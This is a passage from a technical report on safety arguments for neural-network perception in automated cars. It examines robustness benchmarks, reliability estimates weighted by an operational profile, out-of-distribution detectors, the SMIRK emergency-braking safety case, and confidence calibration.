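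Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that researchers don't need to photograph real bad weather. This conclusion is too strong for a safety argument. Their own fog and night results contradict it, and they compare raw scores, so part of the 0.759 may reflect models that are better in all conditions. Correlation also does not measure the level of performance. If every model scored 20 points lower in real snow than in artificial snow, the correlation would still be 0.867, but a car that had only just met its target in artificial snow would miss it in real snow.

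*DispBench* (2025), a benchmark for estimating depth from pairs of images, already relies on the correlation that Agnihotri and colleagues found in pixel labelling. The paper calls it "a safe assumption" that the same would hold for estimating motion between images, and then uses artificial corruptions for its own evaluation. The paper may be right, but labelling a road and measuring its distance are different tasks, and fog could easily affect them differently.

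Training data have changed what these scores mean. ImageNet-C tested models on unfamiliar conditions as long as they were trained on clean photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, and easily found noise, blur and bad weather like those in the benchmark. A model trained on such data may score well only because its training images included similar corruptions. If the car has to work in fog, training on fog is sensible, and the score can support a claim about that kind of fog, but not the further claim that the network will cope with conditions nobody thought of.

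Li and colleagues responded with six distortions that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. They tested 58 models, whose scores varied much more than on older benchmarks. These distortions make the test less familiar to the models, but also less like the conditions a car would meet in operation.

Other researchers use real changes in conditions instead of simulated ones. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) varies the actual lighting and camera settings, and *S2R-Bench* (2025) collects real sensor anomalies on roads. Developers who use such data don't have to assume that artificial changes resemble real ones, but they still need to know how often each condition occurs.

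### Calculating the link

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build that frequency into their calculation. Their reliability assessment model estimates $\lambda$, here the probability that a classifier gets its next input wrong. It divides the space of possible inputs into $m$ small cells:

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i \, \lambda_i$$

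$\lambda_i$ is the chance that the classifier is wrong on an input from cell $i$, and $Op_i$ is the chance that the next input falls in that cell. Together, the $Op_i$ values form the *operational profile*, which plays the same role as Burton's $P_{ODD}$.

Robustness testing supplies $\lambda_i$. In the image data sets that Dong and colleagues cite, pictures of different classes are at least a minimum distance apart. If a cell is small enough compared with that distance, everything in it should have the same true label. A tester can therefore start from one labelled image, generate many slightly altered copies and score the classifier's answers without labelling anything else. Because the score counts agreement with the true label, a classifier that always answers "dog" gets no credit for stability alone.

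A simplified example with three cells shows how the weighting works. Real cells are far smaller than "snow", and each covers only a neighbourhood of similar images.

| Cell | Share of inputs | Error rate | Contribution to $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Rain | 9% | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Snow | 1% | 0.3 | 0.0030 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.0048 |

The unweighted mean of the three error rates is about 0.10, more than 20 times the weighted result. A robustness score that averages over conditions, as ImageNet-C does, is also unweighted. But the weighted result depends heavily on the share of snow, because snow produces over 60% of the errors.

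Dong and colleagues first tried the method on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. They estimated $\lambda$ at 0.00489, with a 97.5% confidence upper bound of 0.00490. The classifier's error on ordinary test data was 0.018, nearly four times the bound. If the test points follow the operational profile, the test error should also estimate $\lambda$. The results table also labels some figures as variances, but they fit the published bound only if they are standard deviations. Treating them as variances would raise the bound to about 0.0088, still less than half the test error.

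The estimate was also below the test error in both of the other two-dimensional examples. Dong and colleagues say that these classifiers are very robust and that their method finds a middle point, but this doesn't explain why an upper bound would be lower than the observed error. One possible reason is that the method labels cells with no data by a vote among the classifier's own answers. If the classifier is always wrong in such a cell, the method counts no errors there.

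Photographs have far too many cells to examine one by one. For these, the method compresses each image to a handful of numbers, estimates the operational profile from the compressed data, and tests a sample of neighbourhoods. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reversed the ranking of two networks:

| Network | Error on test images | Estimated $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
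| Adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

The estimate assumes that inputs are spread evenly through each neighbourhood, so it adds a lot of random pixel noise to every image. The second network is the better choice if a real camera produces such noise, but the first is better if the camera's images look like the test photographs.

The case studies apply the method to larger systems. In one, a simulated underwater vehicle inspects equipment in a tank and must recognise six kinds of object. Dong and colleagues listed possible hazards and drew a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an accident. In one branch, misclassifying an object leads to the vehicle failing to keep a safe distance from it. This links errors to hazards, which robustness scores do not do. They could not set a numerical safety target, so they proposed human divers as the benchmark, but noted that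 data on divers' performance may be lacking. Adversarial training lowered the estimated $\lambda$ for this vehicle.

In another case study, where a real wheeled robot recognised five kinds of traffic sign, the same training reduced the detector's average precision on test data from 0.99 to 0.80. Dong and colleagues warn that such a loss can make the system less reliable. A third study used a medical model that predicts the severity of COVID-19 in cancer patients. The study's estimate matched the result of drawing 100,000 random samples, which supports the arithmetic but not the operational profile. None of the studies compares an estimate with failures later counted in use.

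### Where the assumptions end up

Dong and colleagues number the assumptions behind their calculation, which few robustness papers do:

1. A minimum distance separates inputs with different true labels, and the existing data are enough to estimate it.
2. The data set follows the operational profile.
3. All inputs in a small enough cell share one true label.
4. The classifier does better than random guessing in every cell.
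5. Inputs are evenly distributed within each cell.
6. The error rates and cell probabilities are independent unknowns.
7. For images, most of the uncertainty comes from sampling neighbourhoods, so the method can ignore errors in the other estimates.

Assumptions 1, 3 and 4 are the conditions for a stable output to be correct. A reviewer can challenge them directly, for example by looking for a group of images on which the classifier does worse than chance. Dong and colleagues themselves call assumption 6 hard to justify in practice.

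The second and fifth assumptions cover two questions from the earlier table, whether the changes occur in operation and whether the test images represent the domain. The method moves both questions into the operational profile without answering them. Dong and colleagues concede that training data often fail the second assumption, because developers tend to collect equal numbers of each class. If no image in the data shows a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk, the cells for such images get almost no weight, and a 100% error rate there would hardly affect $\lambda$. Dong and colleagues suggest updating the profile as the system runs, which helps with conditions that turn out to be common but reacts slowly to rare ones.

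The calculation also treats successive inputs as independent. To make that reasonable, Dong and colleagues count only the first image in which an object appears and leave tracking for future work. The estimate therefore doesn't cover whether the network misses the same pedestrian five times in a row.

Developers who are uncertain of the profile can still use the formula to work out which profiles would meet a limit on $\lambda$. If the limit in the toy case were 0.005, snow could make up at most about 1.07% of inputs, assuming that it replaced clear days. The developers may be unable to prove that snow stays below that level in every city and every winter, but they can forbid the car to drive in snow, provided it can reliably detect snow.

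## What does out-of-distribution detection show about safety?

A car that must not drive in snow has to recognise snow, including kinds of snow that its developers never photographed. Developers use out-of-distribution (OoD) detection to flag such unfamiliar inputs. To use it in a safety argument, they need to know how many of the car's failures involve unfamiliar inputs and how many of those the detector catches.

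### Scores, thresholds and fallbacks

A detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it looks. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the input and the system starts a fallback, such as slowing down or prompting a person to take over.

There are two common ways of computing the score, according to Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (a different team from the one behind LAION-C). Feature-based detectors use the features of an image, which are the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. A well-known example is the Mahalanobis distance:

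$$D(x) = \min_c\; (e(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (e(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $e(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$, $\mu_c$ is the average feature list for training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how features vary around those averages. A large $D(x)$ means the image is far from every class the network has learned. Logit-based detectors instead use the network's final scores for each class. The simplest one flags an image if the highest class probability is low, so it uses the network's confidence as a measure of familiarity.

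Researchers usually test a detector on a mixture of familiar images, held back from the same source as the training data, and unfamiliar images from elsewhere. They report two main figures:

- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.
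- **FPR@95** is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better.

The "95" in FPR@95 refers to familiar images. A detector that flags 95% of unfamiliar images at this threshold has an FPR@95 of 5%.

The usefulness of a flag depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but neither figure does. Suppose that a detector with an FPR@95 of 5% examines 10,000 images, of which 100 are unfamiliar. It flags 95 of those and 495 of the 9,900 familiar images, so only about 16% of its flags are correct. If a car's camera takes ten images per second, the detector raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. The car could not slow down each time, so the developers would have to raise the threshold, and the detector would probably then miss more unfamiliar images than the benchmark figure suggests. AUROC doesn't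 solve this problem, because it summarises performance across all thresholds and the car will use only one.

### Burton and Herd's three doubts

Burton and Herd apply the three types of assertion to OoD detection for a pedestrian recogniser. The claim they examine is that measures in the system's architecture are sufficient to mitigate the network's remaining insufficiencies. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* lists a doubt and some remedies for each type:

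| Assertion | Doubt | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Context | It is hard to define which inputs are OoD | Detect all obstacles, human or not; restrict the environment; keep collecting observations in operation |
| Solution | It is hard to determine how effective the detector is | Run dedicated tests, including tests with synthetic and augmented data |
| Inference | OoD inputs may have little effect on the overall failure rate | Analyse safety systematically, with experiments on whether OoD inputs cause errors and how often they occur |

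The doubt about context arises even with simple photographs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the test images of CIFAR-10 in three steps. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. There is no obvious point at which the images become OoD. If testers classify images from the first step as OoD, the detector will have to reject images that the network usually gets right.

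Guérin and colleagues consider a less arbitrary definition, in which a set of images is OoD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. This would help an engineer decide whether a city's winter images are a problem, but it wouldn't help determine how a car should respond to a single image, because accuracy is a property of the whole set.

"Unfamiliar" can also mean several different things. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign recogniser for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may appear in too few training images. The network may also have failed to learn another sign because of how the developers trained it. Hodge and colleagues call all three cases out-of-distribution (OoD).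 A detector that measures distance from the training data might catch the Chinese sign, but it is much less likely to flag a sign that was in the training data.

The solution is in doubt partly because the context is in doubt, since testing the detector requires a definition of what it should detect. Burton and Herd add that testers must distinguish failures caused by OoD inputs from other failures. Synthetic images can supply many examples of rare events, but they may be a poor guide to a detector's performance on real inputs, as artificial fog was for networks.

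The doubt about the inference is the most serious for safety because it remains even if everyone agrees on the definition and the detector works. Burton and Herd attribute this doubt to a lack of insight into why the network fails.

### How much of the failure rate can a detector remove?

A simple formula shows what the developers would need to know. Let $p$ be the share of encounters with pedestrians that are OoD, $f_o$ the failure rate in those encounters, and $f_i$ the failure rate in all others. The detector catches a share $c$ of the OoD failures, and the fallback prevents harm in a share $b$ of the cases caught. The remaining failure rate is then

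$$\lambda = p\,f_o\,(1 - c\,b) + (1-p)\,f_i$$

The figures below are illustrative and do not come from a real car. They assume that 20% of OoD encounters fail without a detector, that 0.1% of other encounters fail, and that the fallback works 90% of the time.

| OoD share of encounters | Share of OoD failures caught | Failure rate without detector | Failure rate with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 0.299% | 0.128% |
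| 0.1% | 95% | 0.120% | 0.103% |
| 1% | 75% | 0.299% | 0.164% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.299% | 0.209% |

The top two rows describe the same detector and fallback, which remove 57% of failures when 1% of encounters are OoD but only 14% when 0.1% are. The developers could therefore have an excellent detector and still not know whether it removes a large share of failures.

The other two rows matter because benchmarks measure the share of OoD *inputs* that a detector flags, while the formula uses the share of OoD *failures* that it flags. In this example, 200 out of 1,000 OoD encounters fail. A detector that flags 950 of the 1,000 misses 50, and all 50 could be failures, in which case it catches only 150 of the 200, or 75%. A detector that flags 900 could miss 100 failures and catch only half of them. The failure rate could therefore be as high as 0.164% with a benchmark score of 95%, and as high as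 0.209% with a score of 90%.

Even with a perfect OoD detector and a perfect fallback, the failure rate in the first row would be 0.099%, because those failures happen in familiar conditions. If the acceptance criterion allowed one failure in 10,000, this rate would be about ten times too high. The developers would have to improve the network in ordinary conditions or add a safeguard that doesn't depend on detecting unfamiliar conditions, such as radar.

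False alarms could cause failures of their own. Suppose that the detector also flags 5% of familiar encounters, none of which would have failed, and that the fallback, sudden braking, sometimes causes a crash. In the first row, the detector causes more failures than it prevents if more than about 3% of unnecessary fallbacks end in failure. In the second row, where there are fewer failures to prevent, the limit is about 0.3%.

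Burton and Herd's proposed experiments would help supply values for this formula. Testers can estimate $f_o$ and $f_i$ by comparing errors on unfamiliar and familiar inputs, and $p$ from driving records. An OoD detection benchmark doesn't provide $f_o$, $f_i$, $p$ or $c$.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin and colleagues tested whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a good substitute for detecting errors. They paired each of three sets of small images with nine out-of-distribution (OoD) sets: three with new kinds of object, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the familiar images, and three with adversarial attacks. They used two networks for each pairing, which gave 54 scenarios.

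They first simulated a perfect OoD detector, which flagged every OoD image and no familiar ones. They could do this because they knew where each image came from. They then measured the share of the network's errors that the detector caught. When the OoD images showed new kinds of object, the median share was below 93%, so in at least half the cases the detector missed more than 7% of errors, all of them on familiar images. It caught a smaller share in the scenarios with altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

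The 93% figure is probably too high for a car, because it depends on the proportion of unfamiliar images in the mixture. A network is always wrong about a new kind of object, since the correct answer isn't among its options. If a network classifies 93.7% of familiar images correctly, a perfect OoD detector catches about 94% of its errors when half of all images show new objects, but only about 14% when 1% do.

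Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors across all 54 scenarios. The detectors ranked differently at finding OoD images than at finding errors. Outside-the-Box, which flags features outside the range found in training, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of OoD images. A team that used an OoD benchmark to choose a detector for its car might therefore pick one that misses more errors than another would.

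Guérin and colleagues recommend testing detectors directly on the network's errors, which they call *out-of-model-scope* detection. This is fairly easy, because testers need only labelled images and the network's answers. Aiming to catch errors also affects how developers should build a detector. Networks misclassify some of their own training images, and Outside-the-Box normally treats those images as examples of safe inputs. When Guérin and colleagues removed them, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of flags that were correct.

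A test on errors is much closer to the diagnostic coverage that Burton's model requires, but it still counts every misclassification equally. For the car, the testers would have to count pedestrians missed within braking distance and include runs of misses over several images. They would also need to include unfamiliar images, as Guérin and colleagues recommend, or they would learn only how the detector handles errors in conditions they know.

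### Why a detector may fail together with the network

The pessimistic rows in the table assume that the detector's misses coincide with the network's failures. Li and colleagues give a reason to take this assumption seriously. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a Mahalanobis detector that used these features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so the detector didn't have that information either.

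Similarly, a car's network that has learned to distinguish pedestrians from lamp posts might give a person wrapped in a grey blanket almost the same features as a lamp post. The network would then miss the person, and a detector that used the same features would not flag the image as unusual. Because both errors would have the same cause, the detector would be weakest when safety most depends on it.

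Larger networks reduce this problem but don't remove it. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a network's features to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, using labelled examples of both, which a real detector doesn't have. On a difficult set of new objects, the classifier still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC, even with features from a very large network pre-trained on web data. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible for any feature-based method. That claim is slightly too strong, because their classifier can only draw straight boundaries, and a more flexible one might do better.

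Logit-based detectors have different weaknesses. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, their average FPR@95 was over 60%, so they accepted most of the unfamiliar images. They also tended to flag familiar images that showed several objects, because no single label scored clearly higher than the others.

Some proposed fixes can improve the benchmark score but make the car less safe. In *outlier exposure*, developers add unrelated images to the training data and train the network to give low-confidence predictions for them. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on most of their tests with new kinds of object, but reduced the network's accuracy on familiar objects in altered conditions by more than 10%.

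Outlier exposure could improve the detector and still make the car fail more often. Suppose it raises the share of OoD failures caught from 75% to 85%, but also raises the failure rate in OoD encounters from 20% to 30%. With the other figures from the third row unchanged, the formula gives a total failure rate of about 0.170%, up from 0.164%.

Another fix is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It classified bottles and cans correctly as "anything else" but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. They doubt that developers of automated vehicles could choose representative examples in advance, since the unfamiliar objects would be different each time.

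Methods that estimate uncertainty about the network's parameters have a less obvious problem, because this uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow even though unfamiliar objects still exist. In an experiment with three classes, detection got worse as Li and colleagues added familiar training data.

Li and colleagues disagree with Guérin and colleagues about what a detector is for. If a detector flags a familiar but ambiguous image that the network gets wrong, Li and colleagues would count the flag as a false alarm, while Guérin and colleagues would count it as a success. Guérin and colleagues' view is more useful for the car. A poor result in Li and colleagues' tests therefore shows that a detector often fails to recognise unfamiliar inputs, the ability developers usually claim for it, but does not prove that it is bad at catching failures.

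### What OoD detection can contribute during development

Hodge and colleagues make a broader and more favourable case. They review OoD techniques across the whole life of an autonomous system and find uses for them well before a car meets an unfamiliar object:

| Stage | Use |
|---|---|
| Specification | Define the boundary of the operational design domain and set measurable requirements for detection |
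| Data management | Find gaps and wrong labels in the data, or generate examples near the boundary |
| Training and verification | Find regions where the model performs below a safety threshold, and help decide whether it is ready for release |
| Operation | Flag unusual inputs, gradual changes in the environment and new situations, and prompt updates to the model and safety case |

Using an out-of-distribution detector during development requires weaker inferences than using it as an emergency safeguard. If the detector shows that the training data contain almost no pedestrians in heavy rain, the developers can collect more examples and measure the result. A false alarm at this stage wastes some of an engineer's time, and a missed gap leaves the developers no worse off than before, as long as they don't treat the absence of an alarm as proof that the data are complete.

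During operation, OoD detection can also support a more modest claim, that the assumptions of the safety contract still hold. If a fleet's images drift away from the training data, the developers have a reason to investigate even if no car has crashed. This requires detecting changes across many images, which is easier than catching each dangerous image. Hodge and colleagues give the example of an agricultural robot whose surroundings change as the plants grow.

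They also distinguish *filters*, which are part of the main model, from *wrappers*, which use a separate algorithm. A filter is efficient, but its performance is closely tied to the main model's, as in the dogs and cats example. A wrapper can provide a more independent check, and developers can tailor it to catch familiar inputs that the main model gets wrong. But a separate model trained on the same images can have the same gaps.

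Hodge and colleagues warn against equating OoD with unsafe. They note that some researchers judge how safely a system will operate by the recall or accuracy of an OoD detector. A system can handle an unfamiliar situation safely, and even a detector that is right 99% of the time can leave serious hazards. They add that most research covers how OoD data affect the machine-learning component, but not how they affect the whole system.

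Their advice on requirements closes only part of the gap. They recommend measurable targets, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate, instead of a vague demand for a "robust" detector. Such targets are testable, but if "true positive" means an unfamiliar input that the detector flags, the developers could meet them without catching the failures that matter. A requirement for the pedestrian case should state what share of missed pedestrians within braking distance the detector must catch, and how early.

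### SMIRK, a published safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for a pedestrian recogniser that includes an OoD detector. SMIRK is an open-source emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. It assists a human driver on rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h.

SMIRK decides whether to brake in this order:

1. The radar finds an object, and software calculates that the car will hit it in less than four seconds.
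2. A neural network examines the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If the network reports one, an autoencoder checks whether the image resembles the training data. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, usually less accurately when the image is unfamiliar.
4. A set of rules checks that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian isn't flying.
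5. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes.

In the pedestrian example from the start of this report, an OoD flag makes the car slow down, but in SMIRK it can stop the car from braking. Borg and colleagues included the detector to prevent *ghost braking*, which is braking for something like a traffic cone that the system mistakes for a person. The detector doesn't protect against missed pedestrians, because the autoencoder only examines images in which the network has detected a person.

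Borg and colleagues argue for this choice. In their hazard analysis, they rate a missed pedestrian as more severe than ghost braking, but note that the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver could not counteract it. They therefore require the recogniser to reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. A reader can follow this reasoning from the hazard to the detector, which was not possible in the pedestrian example at the start.

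They also set limits on the errors of the whole recogniser, including the autoencoder. It may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and false positives may occur in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres. Another requirement limits repeated misses in sequences of five images. These limits relate more directly to the hazards than an AUROC would, and if the autoencoder rejects a real pedestrian, that counts as a miss.

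The recogniser's network and autoencoder share a single allowance of 7% for missed pedestrians. If developers set the autoencoder's threshold to accept 95% of real pedestrians, as in an FPR@95 benchmark, it would reject 5%, so the network could miss only about 2%. This assumes that the autoencoder rejects pedestrians at random. If it tends to reject people in unusual clothes, the average could stay within the limit while the system repeatedly failed to brake for the same people.

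The argument for the detector also makes several assumptions about appearance, including that objects which cause ghost braking look unlike the training data. A cone may, but a life-size picture of a person on a billboard probably doesn't. The requirement covers only false positives that don't resemble the training data, so the developers could satisfy it and still have a car that brakes for such billboards.

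The opposite assumption is that real pedestrians do resemble the training data. The test is well designed in this respect. The development images show a casually dressed man, a woman in business-casual clothes and a man in business clothes. The verification images show a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker, none of whom appear in the development images, so testers can find out whether the autoencoder rejects kinds of people it has not encountered. But all eight figures come from one simulator's catalogue, so they vary much less than people on a real road.

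The assumption about OoD objects has weaker support. Borg and colleagues represented them with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders that move across the road. They generated 100 scenarios with these shapes, compared with 4,928 with pedestrians, and kept only the cubes and pyramids for verification. They acknowledge that the simulator particularly limits the validity of such negative examples. A good result would show that the recogniser does not brake for simulated cubes and pyramids. To extend the claim to deer, bins or blowing plastic sheets, the developers would need a reason to think the autoencoder treats them like the simulated shapes.

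Even the definition of the context is unsettled. The operational design domain allows no objects except a single pedestrian, yet the data requirements describe the shapes as objects that may appear in the domain. The detector has almost nothing to detect unless such objects appear, and if they do, the safety case needs an estimate of how often, because that determines how much ghost braking the detector can prevent.

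SMIRK's design also depends on an attentive driver. If developers reused it in a driverless car, nobody would be there to brake when the autoencoder rejected a real pedestrian. Even if the autoencoder and its test scores stayed the same, the developers would have to repeat the hazard analysis, and would probably want the car to slow down when an image was unfamiliar.

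## What do a model's own confidence scores show about safety?

SMIRK brakes only if its combined confidence in a detection reaches a threshold, so whoever sets the threshold needs to know what the confidence score means. A classifier usually uses a function called softmax to convert its raw outputs, called logits, into positive scores that add up to 1. These scores look like probabilities, but *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* warns that they may not match the real chance that the classifier is right.

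A network is *calibrated* if its confidence scores match how often it is correct. In Burton's example, about 80% of the detections a network makes with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. He lists this among the guarantees a safety contract can contain. Research on such scores often cites safety as its motivation, but Aravantinos and Schlicht observe in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that people seldom work out the precise connection to safety engineering.

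### Measuring and correcting the scores

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort $N$ outputs into $S$ bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_s) - \mathrm{conf}(B_s)\big|$$

Here $|B_s|$ is the number of outputs in bin $s$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their average score. If a bin holds a tenth of the outputs and has an average score of 0.9 but an accuracy of 0.7, it adds 0.02 to the total.

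Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where testers draw the bins, and *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that fixed bins can bias it substantially. More seriously, a useless score can have a perfect ECE. If 80% of a detector's reports are correct, it can attach 0.8 to every report and have no calibration error. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) explains the general case.

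The Brier score avoids this problem. For one image it is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - y_k)^2$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Testers average it over all images, and lower is better. With two possible outcomes, a detection scored 0.8 contributes 0.04 if it is correct and 0.64 if it is wrong. The Brier score improves when the scores are better calibrated and also when they separate right answers from wrong ones.

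Developers can correct poor calibration without retraining the network. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the simplest method, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. It divides every logit in the list $z$ by one number, the temperature $T$:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$$

Developers choose the $T$ that maximizes the probability the network assigns to the true labels of held-out images. A $T$ above 1 lowers the network's confidence. With two outcomes and $T = 2$, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91.

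Temperature scaling leaves classification accuracy unchanged, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out. With two outcomes, it also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so a threshold of 0.81 after scaling rejects the same detections as a threshold of 0.95 did before. Scaling has made the scores better estimates of probability, but it hasn't made the car better at telling good detections from bad ones.

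### Two claims that a score might support

The developers could use calibration as a reason to trust the network's average behaviour. The car's planning software would then treat a score of 0.8 as a one-in-five chance that the detection is wrong. This needs four assumptions:

- The test images have the same mix of conditions as the car's real journeys.
- The scores match accuracy within each hazardous condition, as well as overall.
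- "Correct" in the test means correct enough for the car, including the pedestrian's position.
- The error rate is acceptable. A network that is right 60% of the time and always gives a score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated.

They could also use the score as a runtime signal, so that a low score triggers a fallback such as slowing down. The assumptions are then different:

- Dangerous errors get low scores.
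- The chosen threshold still separates right from wrong when conditions change.
- The fallback works, starts in time and isn't needed too often.
- Every dangerous error comes with a score.

Calibration on a test set doesn't establish any of the second group. The detector that scores every report 0.8 is calibrated, but no threshold can separate its errors from its correct reports.

### An average that hides the night

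Suppose the testers collect 1,000 detections that the network scored 0.8:

| Condition | Detections | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 756 | 84% |
| Night | 100 | 44 | 44% |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The pooled accuracy is exactly 80%, so these detections add nothing to the calibration error. But at night more than half of them are wrong, so a car that braked for them would often brake unnecessarily. If the testers calculated the gap separately for day and night, they would find 0.04 by day and 0.36 by night, with a weighted average of 0.072.

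The Brier score for these detections is 0.16. A network that gave 0.84 by day and 0.44 by night would get a lower, and therefore better, score of about 0.146. However, nobody could tell from 0.16 alone that the trouble is at night.

Temperature scaling can't fix this either, because with two outcomes, a score above 0.5 stays above 0.5 at any temperature. No choice of $T$ can bring 0.8 down to 0.44, even if the developers fit $T$ on night images alone.

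One remedy is to measure calibration separately for each condition that matters, but this takes much more data. With only 100 night detections, the 95% confidence interval around 44% runs from about 34% to 54%. Separate measurement also works only for conditions that somebody thought to separate. The night figure, for example, may average in a worse one for people in dark coats.

Separate figures also help when the mix of conditions changes. If the car moved to a route where half of these detections happened at night, the developers could reweight the results and predict that 64% would be correct. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, which is about language models that grade other models' answers, gives two requirements for such reweighting: the relation between inputs and correct labels must stay the same, and the original data must cover the new conditions. A test set without snow fails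 the second requirement if the car will drive in snow.

### Calibration when conditions change

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of calibration methods on data that differs from the training data. They applied 16 types of distortion at five intensities to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, and also tested text and advertising data. Calibration got worse with every method as the data moved away from the training data, and good calibration on familiar data did not usually carry over. Temperature scaling worked well for familiar images and small changes, but other methods did better as the changes grew. On the advertising data, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

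The best method overall was an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. Five networks gave most of the benefit, but even ensembles became less reliable as the changes grew.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image classifiers with three older ones. The older networks tended to be overconfident, but the recent ones were underconfident on familiar ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt, one of the recent networks, was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). On the new photographs of ImageNetV2, ECE rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 for the older networks and fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 for the recent ones.

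Hekler and colleagues explain that a change in conditions tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy in all these networks. The recent ones start with too little confidence, so the two errors partly cancel. How well they cancel depends on the network and the size of the change. This cancellation does not show that the recent networks recognise unfamiliar conditions.

Recalibration can therefore improve confidence scores on familiar images but make them worse in bad conditions. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016, which would look excellent in a safety case. But for EVA, another recent network, the same correction raised ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 over the uncorrected scores at the two highest levels of artificial corruption, because it removed the underconfidence that had helped in those conditions.

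Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested calibration under real changes, such as new medical scanners, different patient populations and cameras in new places. Models that started from large pre-trained networks were better calibrated under these changes than models trained from scratch, and ensembles improved calibration further.

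They also found that developers can improve a single network's calibration under changed conditions by adding a few images unrelated to the task, in this case photographs of textures, when they fit the temperature. However, this often made calibration worse on familiar data. For ensembles, it often made calibration worse under changed conditions too. A developer therefore can't assume that two techniques that each help alone will help in combination.

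None of the eight tasks involved driving. Hekler and colleagues found that findings from web photographs transferred poorly to medical images, so without a new test there is little reason to expect either set of results to apply to street scenes.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) proposes a new calibration objective for cases where the mix of inputs changes, and reports lower calibration error on simulated data. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) examines disagreement between the people who label the images. If half of them would count a person on a scooter as a pedestrian, a network could be calibrated against one official label and still be overconfident about a question people disagree on.

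### Counting the errors that get through

Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, start from the runtime use. If a network mistakes a pedestrian for a static object with high confidence, the result can be dramatic. The same mistake with low confidence can trigger a fallback and avoid a collision. They therefore call an output "certain" if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and count two things:

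- The **remaining error rate** is the number of certain but wrong outputs divided by the number of all outputs.
- The **remaining accuracy rate** is the number of certain and correct outputs divided by the number of all outputs.

A system that rejected everything would have a remaining error rate of zero, but its remaining accuracy rate would also be zero, so the two rates together show how much accuracy is lost for the gain in safety.

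On CIFAR-10, Henne and colleagues could reduce the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2% if they accepted a remaining accuracy rate of 75%. The other 23% of images would go to the fallback. Since the network classified about 88% of all images correctly, the fallback would receive roughly ten misclassified images and 13 correctly classified ones out of every 100.

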